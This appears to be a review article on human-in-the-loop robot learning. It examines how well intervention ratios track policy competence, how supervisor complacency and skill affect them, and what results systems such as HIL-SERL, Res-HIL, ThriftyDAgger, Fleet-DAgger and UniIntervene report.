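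Instructions can also change when people step in. Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every minor mistake made training less efficient, because the policy came to rely on help. Under their written procedure, operators leave the first severe deviation alone but step in early once the same deviation has happened twice in the same place. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator performs the whole task. An attentive operator who follows these rules will therefore treat identical mistakes differently depending on earlier episodes. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody can follow the procedure strictly during a real session.

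### Clumsy corrections

What the supervisor does after taking over also affects the measured rate, especially when researchers count steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps to the goal after taking it by the number after the best action in the same state, so a perfect action scores 1. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16. Losing two steps near the goal can triple the score, so the averages don't mean that corrections took three times as long as necessary. Still, in 30.1% of takeovers, the robot also ended up further from the goal than when the human took control.

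Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52–70% of corrections. The other interventions may still have been needed, because a robot can be stuck overall even when its next action is as good as the human's. A takeover is therefore only weak evidence that the particular action it replaced was wrong.

People's actions are also more consistent in some states than in others. Zhao and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The operators acted similarly while picking up the knot, but their actions varied widely where the task required precision. This variation affects how long a takeover lasts, because people also fumble in the states where their actions vary most. The finding comes from complete demonstrations and concerns how people steer, so it doesn't show that they are inconsistent about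 when to intervene.

The operator's skill also matters. In another of their tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place, a skilled operator needed 99 steps per successful episode and an unskilled one needed 125. If takeovers lengthen in the same proportion, the unskilled operator would need about a quarter more human-controlled steps to correct the same policy mistakes.

The problem is worse with humanoid robots, where the operator wears motion-capture equipment and has to match the robot's posture before taking over. *ROVE* (2026) reports that even highly skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hand back at first. It treats this adaptation stage separately from the recovery that follows, whereas an ordinary intervention ratio counts both as human control.

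### Watching something that rarely fails

In the illustration, the supervisor's catch rate fell from 90% to 50%. Research on automation gives reasons to expect some decline, although much of that research comes from aviation and driving rather than robot learning.

Psychologists call one kind of monitoring failure *complacency*. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines a person as complacent if they monitor an automated system less often than they should and failures follow. Responding late counts, as does not responding at all. *Automation bias* is a related tendency to accept an automated system's output as correct because checking it takes more effort.

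The usual reference for complacency and automation bias is a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises its conclusion that both involve a lack of monitoring in which attention plays a central role. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also cites the review's findings that the effect occurs in experts as well as novices and that it resists training and instruction. Telling a robot's supervisor to pay attention is therefore unlikely to keep $p$ constant.

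*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied how reliable the automation was. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people doing the task manually. This implies that $N$ and $p$ are linked. As the policy improves and needs help less often, the supervisor may also catch a smaller share of the remaining situations. Whether missed interventions rise or fall depends on which changes faster.

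*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews research in which people became worse at picking out rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watched. Several of these studies found that people cannot sustain attention efficiently for hours. The paper also notes that operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error when a system fails only once in 10 million hours. A policy fails every few minutes at the start of training, so the comparison with such systems fits a deployed robot or the end of a long training run much better than the first hour.

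Driving studies suggest that attention can lapse within a short time. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* used electrical responses of the brain to study drivers' attention, and cites earlier work in which drivers reacted slowly when the car prompted them to resume control. Contact with the controls, whether a steering wheel or a SpaceMouse, is weak evidence that a person is watching. Some cars measure force on the steering wheel to check that the driver is engaged, but *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can defeat this check by placing an object on the wheel.

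Supervising a robot is harder with a second task. In the user study of *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, participants had to classify objects while supervising a robot, and reported difficulty dividing their attention. A low intervention rate saves labour when supervisors can do other work, but that work is also likely to lower $p$ and so make the rate a less reliable measure of the policy.

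One remedy is to let the robot ask for help. One system predicts how well the robot can recover alone and how much a human could help, and it mostly sent alerts when the robot seemed unlikely to recover alone. Most participants in the study by Jiang and colleagues also preferred a robot that asks. The share of problems caught then depends largely on how well the system detects them, and a supervisor who has learned to wait for alerts may notice little without one.

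Supervisors may also lose the skill of intervening. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recalls Bainbridge's argument from four decades ago that as automation becomes more reliable, people take over less often and get less practice, while the situations that still need them become more demanding. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at monitoring and at responding to failures. It uses the analogy of a lumberjack, for whom taller trees fall harder. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) applies these concerns to people who work repeatedly with AI agents.

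Some evidence points away from complacency. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) hypothesized that people would trust a highly competent robot and expect a failing attempt to succeed until it was too late to correct it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that people in this earlier study instead tended to intervene earlier when the robot appeared more competent, sometimes unnecessarily. If this holds more widely, a better policy could raise $U$ and make the intervention rate overstate how much help the policy needs. People may be quick to intervene in short sessions with a new robot and slow to intervene in long sessions with a familiar one, but the robot studies cannot settle this, because Teegavarapu and colleagues, Korkmaz and Bıyık, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how well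 people detect failures after many hours of supervision.

### Complacent or experienced?

Experience can be a more favourable explanation for a supervisor intervening less. Someone who has watched a robot for months knows which deviations are harmless. They have seen the arm wobble above the hole and recover many times, so they leave it alone. In the equation, $U$ falls while $p$ stays the same. In the probit model, experience and complacency both raise the supervisor's expectations of the robot, but they differ in whether those expectations are correct.

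The tunnel experiment supports this explanation. Jiang and colleagues sorted participants into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators. Everyone watched the same four recorded runs and could intervene once in each by giving the robot a point to drive to. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. The experienced operators gave the robot time to free itself, and one said after a run that the robot would probably have corrected itself with a little more patience.

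The researchers then continued each simulation from the moment of intervention and compared the area explored with what the robot covered alone. The robot covered more ground with help from experienced and intermediate operators than it did alone. The novices' interventions made no significant difference, and some made matters worse. The people who waited longer also helped more, so inattention is an unlikely explanation for their waiting.

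The experiment shows that experienced people can judge when to wait, but the evidence is limited. Only five participants were experienced, and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty because they treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person supplied four. More importantly, every run contained a planned failure and participants knew they were there to intervene, so the experiment doesn't show whether experienced people stay alert through a month in which almost nothing goes wrong.

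A takeover count alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the policy does not change, and every 1,000 episodes contain 100 deviations that need help and 200 harmless ones.

| Per 1,000 episodes | First month | Later, if experienced | Later, if complacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed interventions | 90 | 90 | 65 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Observed interventions | 120 | 95 | 95 |
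| Deviations the supervisor let pass | 180 | 205 | 205 |
| Let pass and ended in failure | 10 (6%) | 10 (5%) | 35 (17%) |

Both later supervisors intervene 95 times and let 205 deviations pass, but the outcomes of those 205 deviations differ, so distinguishing the supervisors requires data on those outcomes. Someone other than the supervisor has to identify the allowed deviations, because a complacent supervisor will have missed many of them. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes suitable records for a different setting, in which software handles some security alerts without showing them to a person. The system would keep every such case for later audit and regularly require a human to review a sample. The paper offers this as a design and has not yet tested its central claim that signals from the operator's surroundings predict when their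 reviews get worse.

A learning robot's policy changes at the same time as its supervisor, which makes the two changes hard to separate. Recorded runs like those of Jiang and colleagues could help. Researchers could show the same supervisors a fixed set of runs at the start of a project and again months later, mixed into long stretches of uneventful operation, and simulate what would have happened without each intervention. They could also measure reaction times. An experienced supervisor who waits out a harmless wobble should still react quickly when the robot is about to do something irreversible, whereas a complacent one will react late in both cases.

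Supervisors' own assessments are a poor measure of how well they are doing. Among the 19 participants in the tunnel study who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0 and experienced operators 6.8.

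## Does the intervention rate fall as the policy learns?

A simple model gives a first idea of how fast the intervention ratio should fall. Suppose the policy makes an error with probability $e$ at each step it controls, and the supervisor answers every error with a takeover of $L$ steps. The policy then runs for $1/e$ steps on average between takeovers, so the share of steps under human control is

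$$\frac{L}{L + 1/e} = \frac{eL}{1 + eL}$$

Now suppose that nobody is there to help, and that a single error ruins the attempt. A task of $N$ steps then succeeds with probability $(1-e)^N$. With $L = 25$, the model gives these values:

| Errors per step, $e$ | Intervention ratio | Unaided success, 100-step task | Unaided success, 300-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 33% | 13% | 0.2% |
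| 0.002 | 4.8% | 82% | 55% |
| 0.0002 | 0.5% | 98% | 94% |

The ratio is least sensitive to the policy's errors at the start of training, when the human is in control most of the time. Halving the error probability from 0.4 to 0.2 per step lowers the ratio only from 91% to 83%, which could look like a plateau on a noisy graph. A tenfold reduction from 0.2 to 0.02 then lowers it to 33%, and another, to 0.002, lowers it sevenfold to about 5%.

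At the low end, a small difference in the ratio can mean a large difference in how often the policy fails. In a 100-step task, a policy with a ratio of 4.8% fails in almost one attempt in five, while one with a ratio of 0.5% fails in one in fifty. The same ratio implies a lower success rate on a longer task.

The formula depends only on the product $eL$, so shorter takeovers lower the ratio as much as rarer errors do. If an operator gets better with the controls and needs 10 steps per correction instead of 25, the ratio falls from 33% to 17% even if the policy hasn't improved. The formula also leaves out that supervisors miss some errors and correct some harmless ones, and that policies recover from some errors without help.

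### Learning curves from robot arms

In the HIL-SERL experiments of Luo and colleagues, training took one hour for fitting a solid-state drive into a computer, an hour and a half for inserting a memory card, and two and a half hours for picking up and plugging in a USB cable. The trained policies succeeded 100% of the time on all three tasks. Policies that only imitated the same amount of human data succeeded 79%, 29% and 26% of the time, respectively, so the amount of human help is a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs. The intervention rate in HIL-SERL also falls partly because the human operators are told to intervene less as the policy improves.

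Iavorskaia and colleagues kept the same intervention rule throughout training. The operator takes over when the current motion is likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot can't recover from, and hands back control once the robot can recover. Their system, Res-HIL, freezes a policy learned from 20 demonstrations and trains a second network to add corrections to its actions. They tested it on two versions of peg insertion. The peg starts up to 15 degrees out of line about one axis in the easy version and up to 25 degrees in the hard version, where the gripper also tilts by up to 10 degrees about each of two other axes.

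The frozen policy alone succeeded in 36% of attempts on the easy peg and 28% on the hard one. With Res-HIL, success on the easy peg reached 100% within ten minutes, and the intervention ratio approached zero as training continued. On the hard peg, success was 64% after ten minutes and 96% after 45, and the operator had to keep helping for longer. Here the intervention ratio fell as the policy improved, much as the model predicts.

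HIL-SERL had a higher intervention ratio than Res-HIL on the same two pegs, but its final success rates of 100% and 94% were almost identical to Res-HIL's, so the ratios would be little help in choosing between the finished policies. The difference in ratio corresponds to a difference in learning speed. After ten minutes, HIL-SERL had reached 90% success on the easy peg and only 30% on the hard one.

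Teegavarapu and colleagues used their study of human supervisors to design Q-OIL, which treats corrections as hints about where to explore. The algorithm adds a bonus to the reward for every step a human controls. If the bonus spread to earlier steps in the usual way, it would also reward the mistakes that led to the takeover. Q-OIL therefore trains two value networks. The first learns from the task reward alone. The second, which guides the policy, includes the bonus but takes its estimates of future value from the first. The bonus has less influence as interventions become rarer.

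One person supervised a real robot arm as it learned to drop a pen into a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than with the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. They then used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained policy on two tasks for a pair of arms, and compared it with a baseline that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections. The first task was to stretch the side pocket of a backpack and insert a bottle. The supervisor was in control for 18.1% of training steps with Q-OIL and 25.2% with the baseline, and the trained policies succeeded in 50% and 0% of 30 attempts, respectively. The second task was to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. The supervisor was in control for 10.7% of steps with Q-OIL and 23.8% with the baseline, and the success rates were 70% and 30%. Each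 policy had only ten attempts at pouring, so chance could explain that difference in success.

On the backpack task, the baseline needed 36 takeovers and Q-OIL needed 17, a reduction of 53%, but the ratio fell by only 28%. If both training runs had the same number of steps, the average takeover lasted about one and a half times as long with Q-OIL as with the baseline. Perhaps the remaining mistakes were the ones that took longest to correct.

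An older system, Sirius, which Liu and colleagues described in *Robot Learning on the Job*, updated its policy in rounds. In each round, the robot worked under a fixed policy and an operator corrected it, while a new policy learned from the accumulated data. They tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Over three rounds, the share of human-controlled steps fell on all four tasks, and the policy succeeded more often on its own. For one simulated task, fitting a nut onto a column, they also report that takeovers became less frequent and shorter.

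The policy in Sirius does not change within a round, so each ratio describes a single policy, whereas most curves average over a policy that changes every few minutes. But the rounds had an unusual stopping rule, under which each one ran until the number of human-controlled steps reached a third of the number in the initial demonstrations. The operator therefore steered about the same amount in every round, and the ratio fell because the robot did more work before the quota was full. With a quota of 3,000 steps, for instance, a fall from 30% to 10% means the round grew from 10,000 steps to 30,000. This is still good evidence of a better policy, although the operator had to watch for three times as long.

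### A supervisor that cannot get tired

All these curves depend on people, who may change during training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, removed this uncertainty by replacing the person with a set of rules. Their system, AutoSERL, records a single human demonstration and uses it to decide when to intervene:

1. A window slides along the demonstrated path, one point per time step. If the arm is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, a motion planner steers it there, unless this would pull the arm backwards along the path.
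2. If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target object, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
3. Once the policy completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches off all further interventions.

On six tasks, including inserting a plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer, the number of automatic interventions fell gradually during training. Human fatigue or growing trust cannot explain this, so until the third rule applies, the decline must come from the arm's behaviour. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the policy was getting closer to the demonstrated behaviour. More precisely, the arm stayed near the demonstrated path or ahead of the window, and got stuck less often. The rules do not require the arm to match the demonstration's speed, and on the plug task the trained policy took 54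 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

AutoSERL tested its policies separately with all automatic help disabled, so its success rates measure ability rather than closeness to a demonstration. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, the policies succeeded in all 50 attempts on every task.

The third rule is part of the reason the intervention rate ends at zero. When Liu and colleagues removed it for the drawer task, performance peaked at about 19,500 steps and then got worse. They suggest that the policy came to rely on the corrections, or that the system mistook small, careful movements for being stuck and interrupted them. An automatic supervisor can therefore also raise false alarms, and will keep raising them as long as its rule misjudges the situation.

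### High ratios with good policies

As a control, Iavorskaia and colleagues removed the part of Res-HIL that penalises the policy for the last three steps before a takeover. On the easy peg, this version needed persistent human help for all 30 minutes of training, but it succeeded in 92% of attempts when tested without help. Another version, without the part that imitates human corrections, also had a high intervention ratio for most of its training, but succeeded in only 20% of attempts. The high intervention ratios during training therefore did not reveal the large difference in how well the two policies performed on their own.

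The paper does not explain why a policy that succeeds in 92% of attempts needed so much help. The policy may have kept making movements that looked bad but that it could have recovered from alone. Many reinforcement learners also add random variation to their actions during training to explore, so the operator may have been correcting a clumsier policy than the one tested.

A supervisor can also disagree with a policy that has learned a different way to do the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared about 40,000 human corrections with what the fully trained policy would have done in the same states. According to their reference value function, the final policy's actions were at least as good as the human's, and often different. Humans and policies had similar success rates, around 70–80%, so the researchers conclude that the two had settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object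 from the left rather than the right. Someone who expects a grasp from the right may take over when the arm moves left, even if it was about to succeed. Training the policy to imitate such corrections can then make it waver between the two solutions.

The ratio also rises when the task gets harder. Suppose the policy from the model that makes 0.002 errors per step on easy pegs, with a ratio of 4.8%, makes 0.02 on hard ones. If hard pegs come to make up half of the steps it controls, its average error probability becomes 0.011 and the ratio rises to 22%. The policy is unchanged, but its supervisor has started to collect the corrections it most needs. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues began to vary the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres, the timing of interventions changed, so they altered AutoSERL's procedure to keep the automatic help on for the entire training.

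In other cases, the intervention rate plateaus because the policy isn't learning. In a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, four people supervised simulated robots, and HIL-SERL's learning algorithm required substantially more intervention than Q-OIL and failed to learn the tasks within the steps allowed. An early plateau can therefore occur when the policy is learning rapidly but the intervention ratio barely changes, or when the policy isn't learning at all. A few attempts without human help would show which is happening.

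### Low ratios with bad policies

The reverse case is more worrying, because people may stop supervising when the ratio is low. Zhao and colleagues compared their system, SiLRI, with HG-DAgger and two reinforcement learning methods. To their surprise, HG-DAgger did better than the others in the first ten minutes, with a similar or lower intervention ratio. They attribute this to their larger workspace, where objects could move by up to 30 centimetres along each axis, compared with less than 10 in earlier studies. Reinforcement learning needs time to explore a space that large, whereas imitation learning can copy the operator straight away.

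HG-DAgger's advantage did not last. On the knot-hanging task, people's corrections were often slow and awkward. As more of them entered the training data, HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40%, while SiLRI reached a stable 100% after an hour. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar decline in a version of SiLRI that gave imitation a fixed weight. Within ten minutes it could close a rubbish bin without human help, but it got worse as more poor corrections arrived. An intervention ratio recorded at ten minutes would therefore have described a better policy than the one later updates produced.

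Updates can also erase what a policy has learned if the corrections disappear from its training data. As interventions become rare, most new recordings are uneventful, and a system with limited storage has to discard some episodes. Sirius accumulated more than 3,000 episodes on the nut task, and Liu and colleagues tried keeping only 500. When they discarded the episodes with the fewest interventions first, the new policy performed as well as one trained on all the episodes, or better. None of the other four strategies matched training on all the episodes, including discarding those with the most interventions first. A policy that loses its old corrections may start to repeat old mistakes, but the intervention rate will reflect this only when the relevant situations recur.

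A ratio can also be low because the robot meets only easy situations. Zhao and colleagues gave their trained policies 15 attempts at closing the bin from the positions used in training, and 15 more in which someone moved the bin as the gripper approached:

| Policy | Bin stays in place | Bin moves |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93% | 7% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% | 33% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 93% |

A supervisor would rarely have needed to intervene in the first kind of attempt with any of the three policies. The second kind shows that HG-DAgger had learned to handle only a narrow set of states. SiLRI had this weakness too. Its success rate at hanging the knot fell from 100% to 53% when someone moved the knot just before the robot picked it up, mainly because the gripper failed to close.

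The intervention rate can also be zero by design, as in HIL-SERL's Jenga task. In the AutoSERL experiments, Liu and colleagues trained an older algorithm, SERL, with 20 demonstrations and no interventions. Given the training time that AutoSERL needed to master each task, SERL had 0 successes in 50 attempts on four of the six tasks.

### How closely the ratio tracks unaided success

The experiments below report both an intervention ratio and a separate test without human help. The Q-OIL figures are averages over all of training, while the Res-HIL and Sirius results describe changes during training.

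| System and task | Intervention ratio | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|
| Res-HIL, easy peg | falls to nearly zero | 100% |
| Res-HIL, hard peg | stays up for longer | 96% |
| Res-HIL without the penalty, easy peg | persists for 30 minutes | 92% |
| Res-HIL without imitation, easy peg | high for most of 30 minutes | 20% |
| Q-OIL, coffee beans | 10.7% | 70% |
| Q-OIL, backpack | 18.1% | 50% |
| Baseline, coffee beans | 23.8% | 30% |
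| Baseline, backpack | 25.2% | 0% |
| Sirius, four tasks | falls over three rounds | rises over three rounds |

Within a single training run under a constant rule, the intervention ratio usually falls as unaided success rises. The ratio is less reliable for comparing methods. Across the four two-arm results, more successful policies always have lower ratios, but the two baseline runs have nearly the same ratio even though their success rates differ by 30 percentage points. The success rates of the Res-HIL variants differ by 72 points, although operators had to keep helping both.

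Some of the agreement between published success and intervention curves is also true by definition. Zhao and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the policy completes it unaided, so when success reaches 100% on their training curve, the intervention ratio must be zero in every episode counted. One curve therefore can't be used to confirm the other, as a separate test can be used to confirm a training ratio. The separate tests have weaknesses too. For the real tasks in Sirius, Liu and colleagues tried five saved versions of each policy for five attempts each, then gave the best one 32 attempts. If a policy succeeds in 29 of 32 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 76% to 97%.

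Most of these curves also depend on very few people. One operator supervised each task in Sirius, and the real robots had one training run per method. Liu and colleagues warn that the results may reflect that operator's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk. Zhao and colleagues also used one operator per task in their main comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but another operator might have ranked the methods differently. Success rates in the Res-HIL experiments differed by at most 4 percentage points between repetitions, but Iavorskaia and colleagues do not report how many people supervised them. AutoSERL has results from five random seeds, but only for the plug task and without a human.

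Two experiments give some idea of how much the results depend on the person. Teegavarapu and colleagues did 48 training runs in simulation, one for each combination of four people, six methods and two tasks. Q-OIL did best, with fewer interventions than the other methods. In Zhao and colleagues' block-pushing task, SiLRI's success rate, averaged over one skilled and one unskilled operator, stayed around 74% between minutes 50 and 60. HG-DAgger averaged 63% after an hour, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 40%, and an interval calculated from two people is very uncertain.

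## How much does each hour of human effort buy?

The intervention ratio also measures how much of a supervisor's time goes to steering the robot, but it leaves out the time they spend watching it. Suppose a robot needs correcting for 5% of an hour, in 12 takeovers of 15 seconds each. If the supervisor decides when to step in, they steer for 3 minutes and watch for the other 57. A policy that halves the ratio saves them 90 seconds of steering, but they still have to stay for the whole hour.

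When the robot asks for help instead, the supervisor can do other work between requests, but loses some time at each switch. If switching takes 30 seconds per request, the 12 requests add 6 minutes to the 3 minutes of steering. One person could then supervise six such robots, as long as no two needed help at the same time.

### Watching and correcting

The ring-threading experiment of Hoque and colleagues included both arrangements, with HG-DAgger as the human-gated method and ThriftyDAgger as a robot-gated one. Each algorithm ran for 10,000 steps:

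| | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 124 | 84 |
| Steps spent correcting | 1,705 | 4,153 |
| Steps spent watching | 8,295 | 0 |
| Steps free for other work, before switching costs | 0 | 5,847 |
| Unaided success | 57 of 100 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger had a much higher intervention ratio, at 42% compared with 17%, but it left its supervisor free for 5,847 steps, or about 70 for each of the 84 requests. It therefore took up less attention overall, unless switching to the robot and back took more than 70 steps each time. It also produced the better policy, perhaps partly because it had more than twice as many corrections to learn from.

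They also asked ten people to supervise three of these robots at once, for 350 steps per algorithm. With the robot-gated algorithms, participants played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. With HG-DAgger they had no time for the game, because they had to watch all three robots. Participants did a similar amount of correcting with HG-DAgger (198 actions on average) and ThriftyDAgger (179). But with ThriftyDAgger the robots completed 9.2 tasks instead of 5.1, and the participants also found 33 pairs of cards.

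Not every form of robot gating helped. SafeDAgger interrupted participants 22 times, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger. With SafeDAgger, participants found only 18 pairs and the robots completed 3 tasks. Robot gating also leaves robots idle while they wait for a person.

### Return on human effort

With a hundred robots and ten people, somebody or something has to decide which robots get help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed the *return on human effort* as a score for such decisions:

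$$\text{return on human effort} = \frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{R}{1+H}$$

$M$ is the number of humans, $N$ the number of robots, $R$ the total reward the robots earn, and $H$ the total time steps humans spend helping them. $H$ includes the time people spend resetting robots that have fallen over or got stuck, which most intervention ratios leave out. The 1 avoids division by zero when nobody helps. Apart from the 1, the formula is the reward per robot divided by the helping time per human.

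Suppose 10 humans supervise 100 robots. In one month the fleet earns a reward of 5,000 with 499 steps of help, and in the next it earns 4,000 with 199 steps:

$$\frac{10}{100}\cdot\frac{5000}{1+499} = 1.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{10}{100}\cdot\frac{4000}{1+199} = 2.0$$

The return on human help has doubled, but the fleet produces a fifth less. In the first month, the fleet received 300 more steps of help and earned 1,000 more units of reward, or about 3.3 units per extra step. If a step of human time costs less than 3.3 units of reward are worth, the owner was better off in the first month.

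The formula also counts only the time people spend helping. If the ten people were on shift for 100 steps each month, the owner paid for 1,000 steps of work both times, and the reward per paid step fell from 5 to 4. The second month is cheaper only if the people did something useful with their free time, or if the owner can manage with fewer of them. Because of the factor $M/N$, overstaffing can even raise the return. If 20 people had shared the same 199 steps of help, the return would have been 4.0, even though the owner would have been paying twice as many people.

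This model doesn't count the effort of watching the robots or switching between them. Hoque and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they assume that the humans always know what every robot is doing and can move between robots without delay.

### A hundred simulated robots

The experiments used a simulated fleet of 100 robots with 10 supervisors, which were fully trained neural networks rather than humans. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and manipulating a cube with a robot hand. A new algorithm, C.U.R., sends supervisors first to robots that have failed and need a reset, then to robots whose policy is most uncertain, and then to robots that are likely to fail soon. Early in training, however, it leaves failed robots idle and uses the supervisors to teach the others, because a robot with a bad policy will probably fail again soon after a reset.

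C.U.R. had the highest return on all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of the other methods. Those methods included random assignment and one in which supervisors only reset robots and never taught them. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, C.U.R. led by only a small margin. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so a policy that learns from them can be uncertain where it needs no help.

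A high return did not always go with the best policy. After training, the researchers ran the policies for another 10,000 steps in which supervisors could reset the robots but not steer them. The table shows how many times the whole fleet succeeded:

| Task | Trained with random assignment | Trained with C.U.R. | Supervisor's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs | 746 | 771 | 894 |
| Four legs | 207 | 257 | 293 |
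| Robot hand | 7,360 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

On the hand task, random assignment produced a better policy than C.U.R., even though C.U.R. had the higher return during training. C.U.R. probably spent more of its human time on resets, which keep the fleet working but add no examples for the policy to copy. The return on human effort measures what people and robots achieve together, so better scheduling can raise it even when the policy learns less.

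On both walking tasks, the fleet succeeded more often with more supervisors, although 50 were hardly better than 25. The return was highest with 10, so maximizing output takes more supervisors than maximizing return. A single supervisor spent all their time on resets, because robots failed faster than one person could reset them.

### Rates set by a budget

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds at percentiles, so they change as the policy changes. Suppose the budget is 1%, an untrained policy has estimated risks of up to 0.9, and the risk threshold is 0.85. After training, the risks might all be below 0.1 and the threshold might be 0.08. The robot would still ask for help because of risk at about 1% of steps, even though its estimated risks are much lower.

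The rate can fall for a while if an improved policy visits safer states than those the algorithm used to calculate its thresholds. But the algorithm recalculates them after every episode, which cancels much of the drop.

The ring-threading experiment shows how little such a rate reveals about competence. Hoque and colleagues trained three versions of ThriftyDAgger with the same 1% budget:

| Version | Requests per episode | Unaided success |
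|---|---|---|
| Asks because of risk only | 0.79 | 49 of 100 |
| Asks because of novelty only | 0.99 | 49 of 100 |
| Asks because of either | 0.88 | 73 of 100 |

The versions that asked least and most often were equally good, and the best policy came from the one in between.

The budget also doesn't limit how long a person steers. ThriftyDAgger's supervisor controlled 42% of steps on a 1% budget because takeovers averaged about 49 steps. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available. A fleet with that setting would have a lower intervention rate at night even if its policy didn't change.

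### Requests that shrink

A robot-gated system can also learn when a supervisor would want to step in. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, call their algorithm AIM. It trains a network to score the policy's proposed actions, and asks for help when the score is high:

1. The supervisor first watches one or two episodes and corrects the policy in the usual human-gated way.
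2. In every state where the supervisor has acted, the network learns to give the supervisor's action a score of −1. It learns to give the policy's action a score of +1 if the two actions differ by more than a set amount.
3. A second training term spreads the scores to earlier steps, so that the system can ask for help before a mistake.
4. Once the system has asked for help, the supervisor stays in control until the policy would choose a similar action.

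As the policy learns to act like the supervisor, fewer of its actions get a target of +1, and the scores fall. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car driving past traffic cones and a roadblock. After 2,000 training steps, AIM requested help only near these obstacles. After 3,000 it no longer requested help at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it made no requests at all. ThriftyDAgger was still requesting help near both obstacles after 4,000 steps.

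AIM resembles a budget more than this suggests, because it also sets its threshold at a percentile. It requests help when a score is above the 95th percentile of the scores for states stored from the policy's own driving. If all scores fell by the same amount, the threshold would fall with them and the requests would continue. Requests probably become rarer because the stored states include difficult moments that the improved policy now avoids. Takeovers also get shorter as the policy's actions match the supervisor's sooner.

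Cai and colleagues also ran a larger driving test that limited the supervisor's attention to 2,000 steps. Every step the supervisor watched counted towards the limit for the human-gated method PVP, but only the steps the supervisor controlled counted for the robot-gated methods.

| Method | Steps of attention | Steps corrected | All training steps | Share corrected | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
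| PVP | 2,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 19% | 62% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 2,000 | 9,500 | 21% | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 1,900 | 7,700 | 24% | 82% |

AIM had the highest intervention rate of the three and by far the best policy. PVP needed only about a fifth as many corrections as AIM, so it seems to take the least human effort if watching doesn't count. If watching counts as much as correcting, AIM achieved much more with the same attention. But AIM needed almost four times as much driving as PVP, which matters when training uses a real car.

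In a second test, in which the policy had to navigate a maze of rooms, AIM had both a lower intervention rate than ThriftyDAgger (9% against 27%) and a higher success rate (63% against 42%). Intervention rate and success rate were therefore related differently in the two tests. The supervisors in both tests were neural networks, which don't get tired or lose time when they switch tasks. Cai and colleagues did not test AIM with people, so how much working time it would save them is still unknown.

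### An automated helper

People also intervene less when a machine does part of the correcting. UniIntervene, which Deng and colleagues added to HIL-SERL, has three parts. The first predicts the result of the robot's current action and estimates how close that result is to success. The second checks whether this estimate has risen over the last eight steps. If progress has stalled for long enough, the third searches a memory of earlier episodes for a similar situation from which the robot recovered, and steers the arm towards the state it reached in that recovery. A person can still take over if the robot is unsafe or in an unfamiliar situation.

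Human supervisors also tend to step in when progress stalls, so UniIntervene takes over many of the corrections that a person would otherwise make. Deng and colleagues tested it on five real tasks and compared it with HIL-SERL alone and with an older helper that tries to predict failures:

| System | Average human intervention ratio | Average success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 34.3% | 81% |
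| HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 24.6% | 77% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 14.6% | 88% |

With UniIntervene, the human ratio fell by more than half, while success rose by 7 percentage points. A simple formula shows why the two need not move together. If somebody or something other than the policy is in control for a share $d$ of steps, and the helper does a fraction $h$ of that work, the human intervention ratio is

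$$d\,(1-h)$$

With $d$ at 34.3% and no helper, the human ratio is also 34.3%. If a helper does 57% of the correcting, the ratio drops to about 14.7%, even if the policy needs as much correction as before. The older helper had a similar effect in practice. People intervened less than with HIL-SERL alone, but the average success rate was 4 points lower.

The differences in success are also uncertain. Each system had 20 test attempts per task, or 100 in total, and the difference between 81 and 88 successes could easily be due to chance. The reduction in human steering is much clearer than the improvement in the policy. On the whiteboard task, the human ratio fell from 30.5% to 10.9%, while success rose from 85% to 90%, or one more success in 20 attempts.

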